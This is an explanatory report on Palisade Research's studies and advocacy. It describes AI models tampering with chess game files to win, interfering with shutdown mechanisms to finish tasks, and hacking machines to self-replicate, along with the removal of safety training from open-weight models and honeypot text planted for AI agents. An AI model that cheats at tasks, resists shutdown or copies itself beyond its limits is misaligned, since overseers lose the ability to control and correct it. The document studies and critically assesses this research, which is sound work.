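| 2024 | $2.27 million | Ursula, FoxVox, the honeypot, more work on removing safety training |
| 2025 | $3.26 million, roughly $1 million of it dependent on matching | Chess and shutdown studies, hacking contests, Misalignment Bounty |
| 2026 | $1.84 million | Robot demonstration, YouTube channel, self-replication study |

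### Early work, 2023 and 2024

Palisade's first publication, in October 2023, was about Llama 2-Chat, a family of models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Anyone could download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Palisade undid the safety training of one version for less than $200 and reported that the model kept its general abilities. In July 2024 it did the same to the newer Llama 3, which took half an hour on a single chip for the larger of two versions. The models are long obsolete, but the argument applies however good a model is, because once a company releases the weights, anyone who takes the trouble can remove the safety training.

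Two demonstrations followed that month. Ursula takes a person's name, searches the web for recordings of them and trains an imitation of their voice. FoxVox is a browser extension, powered by GPT-4, that rewrites web pages to push a hidden agenda or flatter the reader's biases. Palisade built them so that people could see or try the techniques. Its announcements gave no figures for how many people either would fool.

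Palisade's honeypot, launched in October 2024, is a set of decoy computers that look vulnerable and record whoever attacks them. To pick out AI agents, Palisade plants text that a language model would obey and an ordinary attack program would ignore, and also times the responses. After three months the decoys had logged 7,584,034 interactions, according to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project. These included one confirmed AI agent and seven possible ones, or about one in every million interactions. Palisade raises money by warning about AI, so it had little to gain from finding so few AI agents, which makes its report more credible.

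### Hacking contests and the bounty

In 2025 Palisade put much of its effort into measuring how well AI can hack. It mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. In January it reported that an agent with simple prompts had solved 95% of a standard set of these challenges, although earlier researchers had concluded that models needed elaborate tools to get even modest results.

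If a simple agent could overturn earlier estimates, testers were probably missing other abilities too. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and safety organisations usually do it in-house. In May 2025 Palisade proposed crowdsourcing it by having outsiders compete. It also ran a live contest with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the top human teams, according to Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control*, the post that launched its December 2025 appeal.

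In November 2025 Palisade reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. The teams on either side of it ranked third and seventh in the world. This result is more meaningful than a benchmark percentage because strong human teams were attempting the same problems. But it comes from a single event, and contest puzzles are smaller and tidier than a company's network. Palisade had tried something closer to a real attack in September, when OpenAI's o3 moved through three connected machines in a simulated corporate network and extracted sensitive data from the last.

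A biology study with the research institute RAND suggested that extra pre-training on biology texts was unlikely to make a model a better laboratory assistant, although other approaches probably would.

In October 2025, Palisade reported on the Misalignment Bounty, a public call for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Nine of the 295 submissions won awards. This 3% success rate reflects the strictness of the judging and the quality of the entries, so it is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

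### The chess study

Palisade's first widely reported result of 2025 came from a study in which it told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them or any human player. According to the Chess.com article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, the models always played black, and the study did not give the version of Stockfish. Each model had a text box for its reasoning, which the researchers could read.

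Time (2025) reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials, for instance by tampering with the game's files, and DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. The other five models did not try to cheat without hints from the researchers, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all.

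Palisade had earlier said that o1-preview cheated in all five of its first test runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. If the true rate had been 37% all along, five out of five would happen less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, told Time that the team had left out the higher early rates because they later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's guardrails. Ladish called the published numbers approximate because companies change their models without telling users. Palisade later repeated the experiment with o3, a newer model, and reported a larger effect.

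The task also encouraged cheating. A fair win was practically impossible, and the researchers suspected that calling the opponent "powerful" in the instructions was enough to prompt o1-preview to cheat. In one game, the model wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. The study is therefore good evidence that some models will cheat when they cannot otherwise do what they were told, but weak evidence of how often they cheat when they could succeed honestly.

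### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of the models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed not to.

A team at Google DeepMind thinks unclear instructions explain this resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive. Palisade's test asks the model to solve some maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that will stop it from finishing, without making clear which matters more. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test in which the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the shutdown took priority. The model complied in all 1,000 trials, and did so again when the team added that a newer model would replace it. The same wording worked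 on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request arrived after they had finished the maths.

The DeepMind team also noticed that Gemini often treated the shutdown message as a possible trick. In 33% of the episodes where it did not comply at once in the original version of the test, its reasoning included the idea that the message might be part of the puzzle.

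According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade had also tried clearer, stricter instructions, which mostly reduced the resistance but did not end it, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade accepted ambiguity as a possible cause but said that the proposed explanations "can't be the whole explanation".

The DeepMind team then tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test and found that they worked less well than the team's prompts. This supports the team's view that small changes in wording matter a great deal. However, the team did not test Grok 4, so its result does not explain the behavior of the most resistant model in Palisade's tests.

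In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that the team had missed the point, because a model can be dangerous without valuing its own survival. It only needs to work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, which is true of almost any goal. Clearer instructions can block individual unwanted actions, but nobody can list them all in advance. A defender of the analysis replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the test gives no real evidence of the latter. That seems right about this experiment, but the commenter's worry is about more capable models given longer tasks, which the test was too simple to settle. DeepMind's team also regards the behaviour as a legitimate concern, but sees it as a risk of accidents, not a sign that models have their own agenda.

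Researchers also disagree about how wording affects related tests. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming to avoid shutdown fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the model's goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). But Song, whose team studied models protecting other models from shutdown, told Fortune that the team's prompts had not stressed a goal either.

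### Robots, video and self-replication in 2026

In its December 2025 appeal to donors, Palisade listed several plans for 2026, including work on robots, more video and a study of self-replication. By May it had released something from each of these three, the closest match between a Palisade funding request and the work that followed.

The robot demonstration, released on 12 February 2026, showed shutdown resistance in a physical machine. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it. A week after the release, Palisade launched its YouTube channel and a large video project. It had already reported 800,000 views on Instagram in just over a month, a figure that measures reach but not whether viewers learned anything.

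The self-replication study followed on 7 May. Palisade instructed AI agents to break into deliberately vulnerable computers, install a working copy of a model there and, in some trials, have the copy attack the next machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier, the best rates had been 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's, an outside expert told Live Science for its article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

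The 81% and 33% success rates are for copying Qwen, an openly downloadable model. Claude and GPT-5.4 did not copy their own weights, which their makers keep private. Qwen models did copy themselves, with success rates between 6% and 33%. Much of the coverage blurred this distinction. Min (2026), for example, reported in Euronews that models can "copy themselves". The high figures measure how well the strongest models can carry out the break-in and installation. Escaping from a company's servers with their own weights would be a further and probably much harder step.

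### Reach in the press and in Washington

Time, Fortune, Euronews and Live Science reported on Palisade's studies, and Palisade lists many more outlets. Its policy work is harder to confirm than its press coverage. Palisade says it has briefed dozens of policymakers, including members of Congress and executive branch officials, and that Dave Kasten now leads a full-time presence in Washington. Its briefings often cover other groups' research, such as measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete, so if a briefing changed someone's mind, part of the credit might belong to those researchers.

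Palisade also says it regularly advises Tristan Harris before interviews. Harris's public praise on its donation page is therefore not an independent endorsement.

In its most specific claim about Congress, Palisade quotes Representative Scott Perry as naming it in a House hearing and saying that AI had sometimes furthered its own goals, but it does not give the date. The record of a June 2025 hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists a report on scheming AI that Perry submitted, but that report came from Apollo Research, another safety group. The record lists no Palisade documents. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a talk for other researchers, Volkov also mentioned appearances at Senate hearings but did not name any.

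The evidence that Palisade takes part in expert discussions is firmer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Ben Weinstein-Raun of Palisade among its many contributors, but his role is unclear.

In October 2024 Palisade commented on a Commerce Department proposal to require developers of advanced AI models and operators of large computing clusters to report to the government. Palisade asked for stronger requirements for the most capable models with both civilian and military uses. The proposal grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Nothing suggests that the comment changed policy.

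No known law, rule or company decision can be traced to Palisade's work. In August 2026, members of Congress wrote to the Speaker to demand hearings with the heads of AI companies. They opened with incidents at the companies themselves, writing that test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Palisade had been warning about AI hacking for years, and its briefings may have made some members more willing to act, but the companies' disclosures are the more obvious cause.

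### Criticism of the demonstrations

Some critics think Palisade's results mislead the public once the press reports them. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, Alfaro objected that Time's account of the chess study implied the models had a basic form of consciousness. Time did not claim that, and cheating at chess does not require it, but a headline about a model that "thinks it will lose" makes the misreading easy. The researchers had tried to prevent it. They wrote that making AI agents safe was an unsolved problem but cautioned readers against a Terminator scenario, as Fortune (2025) reported.

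Security specialists criticized the self-replication study on more technical grounds. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the attack as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks and said that criminals using AI were a more realistic worry than a model roaming the internet. Moving a file of about 119 gigabytes would also be easy to notice on a monitored network. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Ladish told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The study does not support a claim that strong, since the target machines were deliberately made vulnerable.

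Both specialists still found the study useful. O'Reilly said the soft targets did not reduce its value, and Watkins called it a warning about where threats were heading. The rise in success rates over a year is probably its most informative result, because the comparison holds even if the targets were easy.

Palisade's record-keeping helps critics check its work. Volkov said that an outside service logs every exchange with a model so that the team cannot alter it later, and that anyone on the team can trace a number in a chart back to the original run. He also said that someone who attacked one study in a viral thread withdrew the accusation after seeing the data. Volkov is the only source for that account, but the DeepMind team did use transcripts that Palisade had published to check its own version of the shutdown test.

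Palisade has acknowledged to donors that current research on AI behaviour, including its own, mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but not when or why it will. It now plans to vary prompts, settings and model versions systematically, and to study the internal workings of open-weight models.
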